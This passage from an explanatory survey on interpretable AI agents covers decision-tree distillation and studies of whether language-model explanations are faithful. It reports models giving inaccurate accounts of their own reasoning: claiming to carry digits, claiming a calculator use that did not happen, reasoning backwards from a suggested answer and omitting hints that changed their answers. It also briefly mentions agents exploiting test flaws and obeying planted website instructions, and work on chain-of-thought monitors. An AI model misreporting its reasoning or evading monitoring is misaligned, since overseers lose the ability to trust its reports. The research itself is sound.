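VIPER repeats the last two steps until it has made 80 trees, then keeps the one that performs best. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to states the network rarely reaches. A tree trained only on the network's games would get little practice at recovering from those states. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues made about 40,000 simpler copies of trained networks for *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), and also found that training copies only on the network's own games worked less well.

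A wrong move costs little when the ball is far away, but it can lose a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER therefore gives each state *s* a weight:

> weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> Q(*s*, *a*)

V(*s*) is the reward the network expects if it follows its own policy, and the second term is what it expects after the worst available action *a*. The weight is the most that a single wrong move could cost. For example, the network might expect these points from the rest of a game:

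| Situation | Up | Stay | Down | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving away | 5.02 | 5.01 | 5.00 | 0.02 |
| Ball about to pass above the paddle | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

When VIPER selects records to fit a tree, it is 50 times as likely to pick the second state as the first. The tree can then use its limited number of questions where they affect the score.

The network won every point, for a score of 21. VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that did the same, and one with 127 nodes that scored 20. DAGGER, an older method that treats all wrong moves as equally bad, needed 7,967 nodes to score 21.

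### Reading 769 nodes

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 endings. The trees in this comparison were at most 16 questions deep, so anyone can trace a single move by answering 16 questions or fewer. Understanding the whole policy is much harder. At one minute per path, reading all 385 paths would take more than six hours, and the reader would still have to work out the overall strategy they produce.

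Kohler and colleagues separate these two tasks, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. They measured the first by how long a computer takes to choose one action and the second by the length of the policy written out as a simple program. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a small network could be written as a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about VIPER, whose deep trees show the rules behind any action but are too large for people to work through.

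The tree is large partly because each question tests only one number. Suppose good play means moving towards where the ball will be in five frames, which depends on its position plus five times its velocity. A tree like this cannot test that sum directly, so it has to approximate it with many small cases, such as "the ball is between 80 and 90 and its velocity is above 2". Each case is readable, but the simple rule they approximate does not appear anywhere in the tree.

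A readable tree is still easier for a computer to check. Bastani and colleagues showed this with a simplified Pong, in which the player only has to stop the ball from falling past the paddle. A tree with 31 nodes lost none of its test games, but a program that searched all possible starting positions found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers found the bad decision in the tree and added a question at the top to override it. The program then proved that the tree would never lose.

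This is close to what an operator needs to know, which is where an agent fails and what to do about it. But the proof required an exact model of how the ball moves, which the researchers did not have for the real Atari game. An operator at the foggy crossing has no such model of the world either. Reading the conditions for a move also might not reveal its purpose, such as whether a Pac-Man agent is chasing a ghost or escaping from one.

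### When the network stays in charge

If the tree makes the decisions, its explanations are faithful, even when the network would have decided differently. Some people might prefer to let the network make the decisions and use the tree only to explain them. The explanations are then post-hoc, because they come from a separate model.

If the tree agrees with the network on 99% of moves and disagreements are independent, the chance of 100 moves without a disagreement is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.9% agreement, it is about 90%. Disagreements probably cluster, however. More 100-move stretches would then be free of them, but the tree could disagree with the network on most moves in a particular situation. Its average agreement would not show this, just as the supply vehicle's average did not show its failures in fog.

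The game score does not measure how often the tree agrees with the network. VIPER is designed to give little weight to states where the choice of move hardly matters, so the tree can differ from the network there without losing points. In the simplified game, the network and the tree both had perfect scores, but the network did not share the tree's failure near the edge. Someone who used the tree to predict the network would have wrongly expected it to fail there. The network may also have had faults that the tree lacked, but Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing.

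Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that all stand-ins have this problem. If a stand-in matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so any stand-in worth having must sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong a tenth of the time and nobody knows when, people cannot trust its explanation of any particular decision.

A display could reduce this problem by running the tree and the network together and showing the tree's reason only when both choose the same action. But they could choose the same action for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether people will be arrested again after leaving jail, using age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a stand-in model could closely match those predictions with a rule based on race, which would wrongly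 suggest that the original model uses race.

The Pong tree could be misleading in a similar way. Its list of numbers leaves out everything else on the screen, so if the network were using the displayed score, as the Amidar agent did, the tree could not show it.

Rudin's argument is about separate models built to imitate a network, so it applies less directly to the Sokoban research, which interprets the network itself. Those interpretations can also be wrong, but the researchers could test them by editing the network's activations.

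### Is a tree easier to explain in principle?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. They considered models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. One question is what minimum change to the inputs would reverse the decision, and another is what minimum set of inputs guarantees it, whatever the other inputs are.

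The small network that controls the supply vehicle illustrates both. When the vehicle stops for an obstacle in fog, removing either the fog or the obstacle is enough to make it drive on. Only the two inputs together guarantee the stop. "No fog" guarantees that the vehicle drives on, whether or not the radar reports an obstacle.

Barceló and colleagues proved how hard these questions are for networks with several layers and for decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

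| Question | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No known method solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Most also believe that Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete problems are harder still.

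The smallest change in inputs that would reverse the answer is easy to find in a tree. A program counts how many inputs would have to change to reach each ending with the opposite answer, and takes the lowest count. A tree with 385 endings needs at most 385 counts. A network has no list of endings, so a program may have to try many combinations of inputs.

Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is harder because there are many possible sets to consider. With a network, even checking one set can be slow. If a set fixes ten of 30 inputs, the other 20 can take more than a million combinations of values, any of which might reverse the decision.

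These are worst-case results. If the usual assumptions in computer science are correct, no method can answer such questions quickly for every network, but they may still be easy to answer for a particular trained network. For example, the network defender described earlier receives 52 bits. If changing three of them reverses a decision, a computer can discover this by trying about 23,500 combinations, which is practical. If it takes 20 changes, there are about 126 trillion combinations of that size alone.

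The results also compare models of similar size, but a tree may have to be far larger than a network to do the same job. A small network can determine whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on, while a tree needs more than a million leaves, because changing any one input always changes the answer. The tree's size would be a problem even though its explanations would be easy to compute relative to that size.

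The results also don't measure how well people understand a model. Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Even by their own measure, the ranking depends on the question. A network with no intermediate layers is easier to interpret than a tree when the task is to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer, but harder when the task is to count how many combinations of inputs lead to "yes".

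There is some practical evidence that trees are easier to analyse. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs in Pong could shift without changing the chosen move. For the tree, the calculation took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a network trained on the same short list of numbers, four states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

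### The case for models that are readable by design

Rudin instead proposes building a readable model from the start and using it to make the decisions. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to understand, at least for structured data with inputs that are meaningful to people. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest from more than 130 factors. A rule list made by a learning algorithm predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, the rule list's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

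Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find wrong assumptions and errors in the data, and correcting those improved performance more.

A readable model also helps people combine its advice with what they know. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not realize this. If they could read the model, they would see that they need to consider the seriousness themselves. The Army's displays were meant to help operators in the same way, by showing which facts an agent had left out.

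Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She accepts that readable models take more effort and expertise to build, but thinks avoiding serious mistakes justifies the extra work.

Rudin's examples are single predictions from tidy records, whereas an agent chooses a series of actions, often from messier inputs. She acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where readability is also harder to define. VIPER avoids that difficulty because its tree receives the ball's position already measured. If a supply vehicle used a camera, the rule "if there is an obstacle, stop" would be readable, but a network might still determine what counted as an obstacle. The operator could then trace every decision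 through the rules without knowing why the vehicle had failed to detect a rock.

Open-ended language input causes a similar problem, but some text tasks are more regular. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model wrote complete policies in code for 16 one-player text games. The code then played without the model and averaged 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. The average slightly overstates the code's advantage, since it did better on three games, worse on five and the same on eight. Two-player games were much harder to put into code because they require reasoning about what the opponent will do.

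Long tasks may need a policy that remembers earlier events or searches ahead. *DiPRL* (2026), which trains policies as short programs, warns that if its programming language has no loops or ways to refer to time, the result may be readable but worse than the best policy. Adding a search could help, but the air traffic controllers' difficulties with Falcon suggest that a search can be hard to follow even when every step can be inspected.

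### The gap in 2025 and 2026

On simple tasks, readable policies now often match networks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 endings. Higher scores are better, and scores for different tasks are not comparable:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
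| Drive a weak car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Swim (simulated robot) | 355 | 355 |
| Land a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Run on two legs (HalfCheetah robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walk on two legs (Walker2d robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree may have beaten the network at landing because the network had learned details that did not generalize. On the last two tasks, the tree earned only 56% and 46% of the network's reward. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the tree's size probably explains this. VIPER's results fit this explanation. Its HalfCheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 96% of its network's reward, although that network was much weaker. A tree that large is readable only in that someone could trace a single decision through it.

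Ringer and Tokic then removed branches to make the trees smaller. On a version of the landing task with continuous controls, a tree with 32 endings earned 78% as much reward as the network, while one with 120 endings earned 59%. Scores varied so much between landings that the best small tree's score may have been partly due to luck.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) deals with the same trade-off in work scheduling. Deeper programs perform better, but people find large ones hard to understand, so the researchers limited theirs to a depth of four.

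Games with many objects are harder to solve with small, readable policies. Kohler and colleagues found such policies for a version of Pong that they described with 20 numbers, but none of their policies could solve Seaquest, an underwater shooting game that they described with 180. A tree gave the best balance of readability and score in Pong, but a small network did in the landing task.

A tree can also be trained without copying a network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains one directly by reinforcement learning, so nothing is lost in copying. In *Code to Control* (2026), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues had a language model write the policy for each game as a short Python program, then revise it using a record of its play, repeating this for up to 20 games. The program chooses moves without the language model, so it provides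 a native explanation of each one.

In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed one line so that the program aimed for the ball's height plus five times its vertical velocity, and made the paddle follow its target more closely. The score rose from −8 to 18. A VIPER tree can only approximate this kind of formula with many separate cases. Reading the formula also helps locate possible failures, because the predicted height will be wrong just before the ball bounces off a wall unless another line corrects it.

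Ahmed and colleagues compared the programs with networks trained for 20 million steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The programs scored higher on three Atari games (Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby), and the networks scored higher on three others (Pong, Breakout and Freeway). The reported scores come from the best game in each run, so they may overstate how well a program usually plays. The programs received lists of objects instead of raw images. Ahmed and colleagues say planning may work better for tasks that require looking far ahead.

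These studies measure the performance of the agent alone. Ringer and Tokic judged readability by how many endings a tree has, and they say that user studies are still needed. A readable agent can be worth having even if it performs slightly worse, as in the fog example, but an operator would find it much harder to make up for a walking robot that lost half its reward.

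## Mental arithmetic in Claude: when a model's stated method is not the one it used

An agent built on a language model can answer questions about its actions in ordinary English, which seems to solve the problem of explaining a neural network. Many researchers treat the text these models write as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces (often called chains of thought), the text a model writes before its answer. An estimated 244 of them presented the traces as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 presented them this way.

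A model's account of its own reasoning is hard to check because usually nobody knows how the model reached its answer. Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked one such account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had got the answer.

### Tracing the sum

Concepts overlap within a network's units, which is called superposition. To get around this, the researchers trained a "replacement model" that approximately reproduces Claude's activations from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many represent something people can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

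For each prompt, a program calculates how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. It drops the weak links, and the researchers group similar features by hand. This gives them a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the diagram by editing Claude itself. For example, they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that it used the state as an intermediate step.

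For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two main paths running side by side:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the path takes from the question | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| What it contributes to the answer | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path produces the sum alone, but the two together are enough. Although the estimate of 92 is three too low, 95 is the only number within five of it that ends in 5.

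The last-digit path works like a memorized addition table, and Claude also uses it in text that contains no sums. In one example, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "6 plus 9" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

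*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a study of other language models, also found a method unlike the one taught in schools. It reports that these models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them much as one adds angles on a clock face. On a ten-hour clock, for instance, moving forward nine hours from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 15.

### The method Claude described

Claude answered "95". When asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to carrying.

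Claude's reply is an unfaithful explanation of how it got 95, but a good argument that 95 is correct. Anyone can check the argument, which is enough for a person who only wants the right sum. It is less useful for predicting when Claude will be wrong.

Someone who carries digits may forget the carry, but only when the ones add up to ten or more. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit can fail on other sums too. For example, 32 + 41 = 73 needs no carry, but if the system estimated the sum at about 79, it would answer 83, the closest number ending in 3. An operator who believed Claude's description of carrying digits might double-check only the sums with a carry and miss this error.

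Most decisions an operator supervises are also harder to verify than a sum. Suppose the supply vehicle's agent reports that it is driving on because the road is clear. The operator can't check the road in the fog, so they need to know whether the agent relied on the radar, an old map or something else.

This one example shows that a model's description of its method can differ from the method it used, but it does not show how often that happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their approach gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases where it worked, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand one diagram overall, and longer to test that understanding, which is too slow for an operator on shift.

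### Why the description and the method can differ

A language model learns to describe addition from text written by people, which often explains sums by carrying. It learns to add as training adjusts its weights to make correct answers more likely, using whatever internal method works. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the stated method and the one used to these two separate ways of learning. Training rewards descriptions that resemble plausible explanations. It doesn't usually check them against the model's computation, and the people who write or rate explanations could not check this themselves.

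*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), following earlier work by Sarkar, makes the stronger argument that a model's explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model produces them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about that process.

That may go too far. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and found that their explanations often made it easier to predict what they would do. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

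The two findings are compatible, because a model may be able to describe which factors it takes into account but not how it combines them. An agent might correctly report that it avoids routes with poor visibility, which would help an operator predict its choices, and still give a false account of how it compared two particular routes.

A correct prediction also does not prove that the model used information about its own workings. Suppose an agent drives a supply vehicle, and its training text includes a manual stating that the vehicle stops for obstacles in fog. The agent could learn to stop and, separately, learn to repeat the manual when asked about its behaviour. Its description would be accurate until an update changed how the agent drove, and it might keep repeating the manual after that.

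*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it matches the model's behaviour and arises from the process it describes. The paper calls the first property "faithfulness" and the second "grounding", so a report can be faithful in this sense without naming the real cause of an action. In one experiment, a model's faithfulness score rose sharply to 0.83 during training on a decision task, although the training did not include self-reports. The paper tests for grounding separately, by looking for a shared cause of the report and the behaviour.

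Models could also be trained to give better explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether a model can learn to describe its own internal representations, and whether it does so better than a different model trained to describe them. But this training needs examples of correct explanations, so researchers must first find out by other means what the model is computing.

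### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) presents evidence that models can report only some of the information they use. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to read the reportable part, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to find patterns that have this effect in general, not just in one sentence. A program can then compare the model's current activations with these patterns and list the words whose patterns match most closely.

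In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence, but partway through, the list showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven".

To find out whether these patterns control what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They divided the model's representation of each item into a part made up of the word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. They then swapped one part or the other for the corresponding part of a different item:

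| What the researchers swapped | How often the new item became one of the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The part made up of word patterns | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The model can also use information that does not appear in the list. In another test, researchers gave it a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. The model used this grammatical information both to produce a suitable adjective and, when asked, to name the part of speech, but "adjective" appeared in the list only when they asked for the part of speech.

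Something similar may have happened with 36 + 59. The rough estimate and the last digit could have determined the answer without Claude being able to report them. Gurnee and colleagues did not test that sum.

Their results also suggest that a model's reports and behaviour can be connected. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the representations that the training had added mostly reversed the improvement.

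An operator's screen could in principle show the list of words while an agent worked. The list might reveal a fault the agent had noticed but not mentioned. When the model read a program with a bug, for example, the list showed that it had recognized one. But the list doesn't by itself give the reason for a decision. As with the Sokoban probes, "fog" could appear without affecting what the agent decided. The method also works only for concepts that correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete.

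### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude gave its answer before it described carrying the one, so the description could not have affected the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and each word the model produces depends on the words it has already written, so the trace can be part of the cause of the answer. It can also be a justification for an answer the model would have given without it.

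Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful written reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was 0.8. This step was faithful, because the researchers' diagram showed that the model had got 0.8 from the square root of 64.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. In one version of the problem, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think the model guessed, but could not rule out one that their method missed.

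In a second version, the prompt included an answer of 4 that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. In the trace, this looks like a calculation leading to 4, although the model started from 4. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach it. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not affect the final answer.

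An operator could easily cause the same problem by asking, "The road is clear, isn't it?" An agent that reasoned backwards from the suggested answer would return the operator's guess with supporting arguments, and the operator might mistake this for independent confirmation.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test for unfaithful traces without looking inside a model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should mention the hint.

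In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long traces before they answer, would mention hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats its design. Chen's team put six kinds of hint in questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Some hints were suggestions from the user, and others were hidden in data accompanying the question. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

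Training models to get more answers right improved these rates only modestly, and the improvement levelled off. In another part of the study, reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, because doing so earned reward. This hint use appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the times one was given. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of these changed answers came with an acknowledgment of the hint. A model's type of training and family predicted this rate better than its size did, so users can't assume that a larger model writes more faithful traces.

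The rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Models ranked by one method could fall in a different order under another.

Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that a short answer leaves out most of what is in the trace. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it.

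Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young cites, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An agent might mention a suspicious instruction but not an old note that makes its job easier, such as "road clear" from the previous shift. If the road were no longer clear, the operator would need to know about that note.

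### When a model has to write things down

These experiments used questions that a model can answer without writing much. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that traces are better evidence on harder tasks, because the model then needs them to reach an answer. Their argument depends on the design of the transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all leading language models.

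A transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation. If every step depends on the one before, the model can do at most 100 steps before it has to write down an intermediate result. It can then read that result into its first layer and do another 100 steps. A calculation of 1,000 steps therefore requires the model to write down intermediate results at least nine times. Adding 36 and 59 takes so few steps that Claude did not have to write any of them down.

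People can usually understand these written steps because the model learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues claim only that the trace must contain some of the reasoning on a sufficiently hard task, not that it contains everything relevant. Models can do some planning without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude sometimes picks a rhyming word before it starts a line of poetry. When they planted a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the planted word 70% of the time.

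Models also often write down their reasoning when they don't have to. These traces have revealed agents exploiting flaws in a test or following instructions planted on a website. Korbak and colleagues give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An operator who read that would know why to stop the payment. They say it is unclear how many of these discoveries came from tasks that required a trace and how many from the models' habit of writing one. The habit is less dependable because later training could change it.

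Experiments by Emmons and colleagues support the argument about hard tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites them as showing that, when a task is difficult enough, the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation and reveals the model's reasoning. Experiments by METR, which evaluates AI models, also suggested that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) recommends treating a trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

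Researchers can test whether a model uses its scratchpad by changing the text in it. Lanham and colleagues cut scratchpads short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether Claude models changed their answers. According to Young, the effect varied greatly between tasks. This is the same kind of test as editing a Sokoban network's plan, but it requires only the ability to change text. It can show that a scratchpad affects the answer, but not that the scratchpad includes everything else that affects it.

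The value of a trace to an operator therefore depends on the task. At the foggy crossing, a language-model agent could probably decide whether to stop without writing anything, so its trace would be weak evidence of its reasons. If the agent spends an hour repairing a program, its trace is more likely to contain steps it needed, but may be too long for the operator to read before approving the repair. Korbak and colleagues propose using an automated monitor to read traces and flag suspicious ones for closer review. They warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without it.

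The advantage may not last. Training that rewards traces for looking good could make them less faithful, and training that rewards only correct answers could make them harder to read. New designs, such as the looped transformer, could also let models do more computation between words. A looped transformer sends activations through the same layers repeatedly. If the 100-layer model went through its layers ten times, it could do all 1,000 steps without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in its GPT-6 Astra alarmed safety experts. They worried most that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

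Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easy each model's traces are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model. A good result for one model may not apply to its successor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the company's previous model's.

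## Exam problems and daily tasks: do language models' explanations help people judge them?

A reasoning trace that leaves out some of what influenced an answer can still help a reader judge whether the answer is right. This is difficult to test when readers can solve the problem themselves, because they may ignore the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore chose problems that participants could not easily solve but whose explanations they could still make some sense of.

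### Eight answers, half of them wrong

The problems came from JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam for engineering students. The 125 participants had finished high school and knew some maths, physics and chemistry. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a fixed $3. There were five groups of 25, who saw:

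- only the answer
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, which is roughly what most commercial models show their users
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, arguing that it was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, arguing both for and against it

DeepSeek-V3, a model that was not used to produce the answers, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations. For the one-sided version, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct even when it was not.

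| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

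"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted all of them, or decided by tossing a coin, would have a false trust of 50%.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures for traces do not fit this. People with a trace accepted almost 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates for right answers, from which the rate for wrong answers follows:

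> wrong answers accepted = 100 − (2 × accuracy − right answers accepted)

This gives 55% with a trace and 53% without, still a much smaller increase than for right answers. Traces and two-sided explanations were equally good at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues also state in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, but by their own measure, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They suggest in a footnote that those participants knew too little to judge from the answer alone whether it was right. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups useful information.

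One-sided explanations come closer to the researchers' description, because people who saw them accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Even so, their false trust was lower, at 58 ÷ (58 + 74) = 44% against 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4) = 47%, because acceptance of right answers rose proportionally more. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore more useful to an operator who wants to know how many of an agent's bad actions will get through.

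All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so two groups would have to differ by some 13 or 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations is well below that. The rise in right answers accepted with a trace is just above it, but this rough calculation doesn't account for the number of comparisons or for each person judging several answers. The paper's results section reports no significance tests.

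If we take the figures at face value, a trace is better when rejecting a right answer is worse than accepting a wrong one, and a two-sided explanation is better in the opposite case. If the stakes are high enough, neither is good enough. In the assembly-line game, accepting a right recommendation gained 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. With those payoffs, even the two-sided group would have lost an average of about 4 cents per answer it accepted, and would have done better to reject every answer.

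### What readers got from the explanations

After each judgement, participants reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations (83%), which came from a model that had not produced the answers, and least often for the traces (56.5%), the only text that R1 had written while working out the answers.

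The published percentages make it possible to work out how people judged the answers in each case:

| How people rated the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 8 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 38 of 49 |

People who found a trace helpful almost always accepted the answer, and caught only 16% of the wrong ones. People who found it unhelpful caught 78%, but also rejected nearly half of the right answers. A confusing trace may have worked as a warning, but a weak one, since 56% of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, compared with 45% of those with traces rated helpful. The judgements may also have influenced the ratings, because participants rated each trace after judging the answer, and someone who had just rejected an answer would be less inclined to call its explanation helpful.

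If untidy reasoning does warn readers, a summary could remove the warning. In the paper's example, R1 checks several times whether a mathematical rule applies, while the summary just applies the rule. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 52% with a summary and 62% with the full trace.

Two-sided explanations have a different weakness. In the same example, R1's answer is right, and the case against it is that someone might mishandle a substitution or forget a factor of a half. It identifies no actual mistake in the answer. If a model always produces objections, the reader has to decide which ones matter. Participants apparently managed this to some extent. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as the group that saw only the answer, so the objections did not simply make them more suspicious.

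Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. When they had no idea how to solve it, their accuracy was 47% with only the answer, 51% with a one-sided explanation, 57% with either a summary or a two-sided explanation, and 59% with a trace. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for such users, but these figures do not show that they work better than traces. The figures do suggest that the one-sided explanation, which participants liked best, helped least when they could not solve the problem.

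The pattern was different when participants said they knew the answer immediately. They were 80% accurate with only R1's answer, 64% with a trace and 62% with a two-sided explanation. This comparison probably includes few answers, since the researchers had chosen people who could not usually solve these problems. But the result resembles the Minecraft one, in which explanations slowed down the players who needed them least.

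### Flawed reasoning for an agreeable verdict

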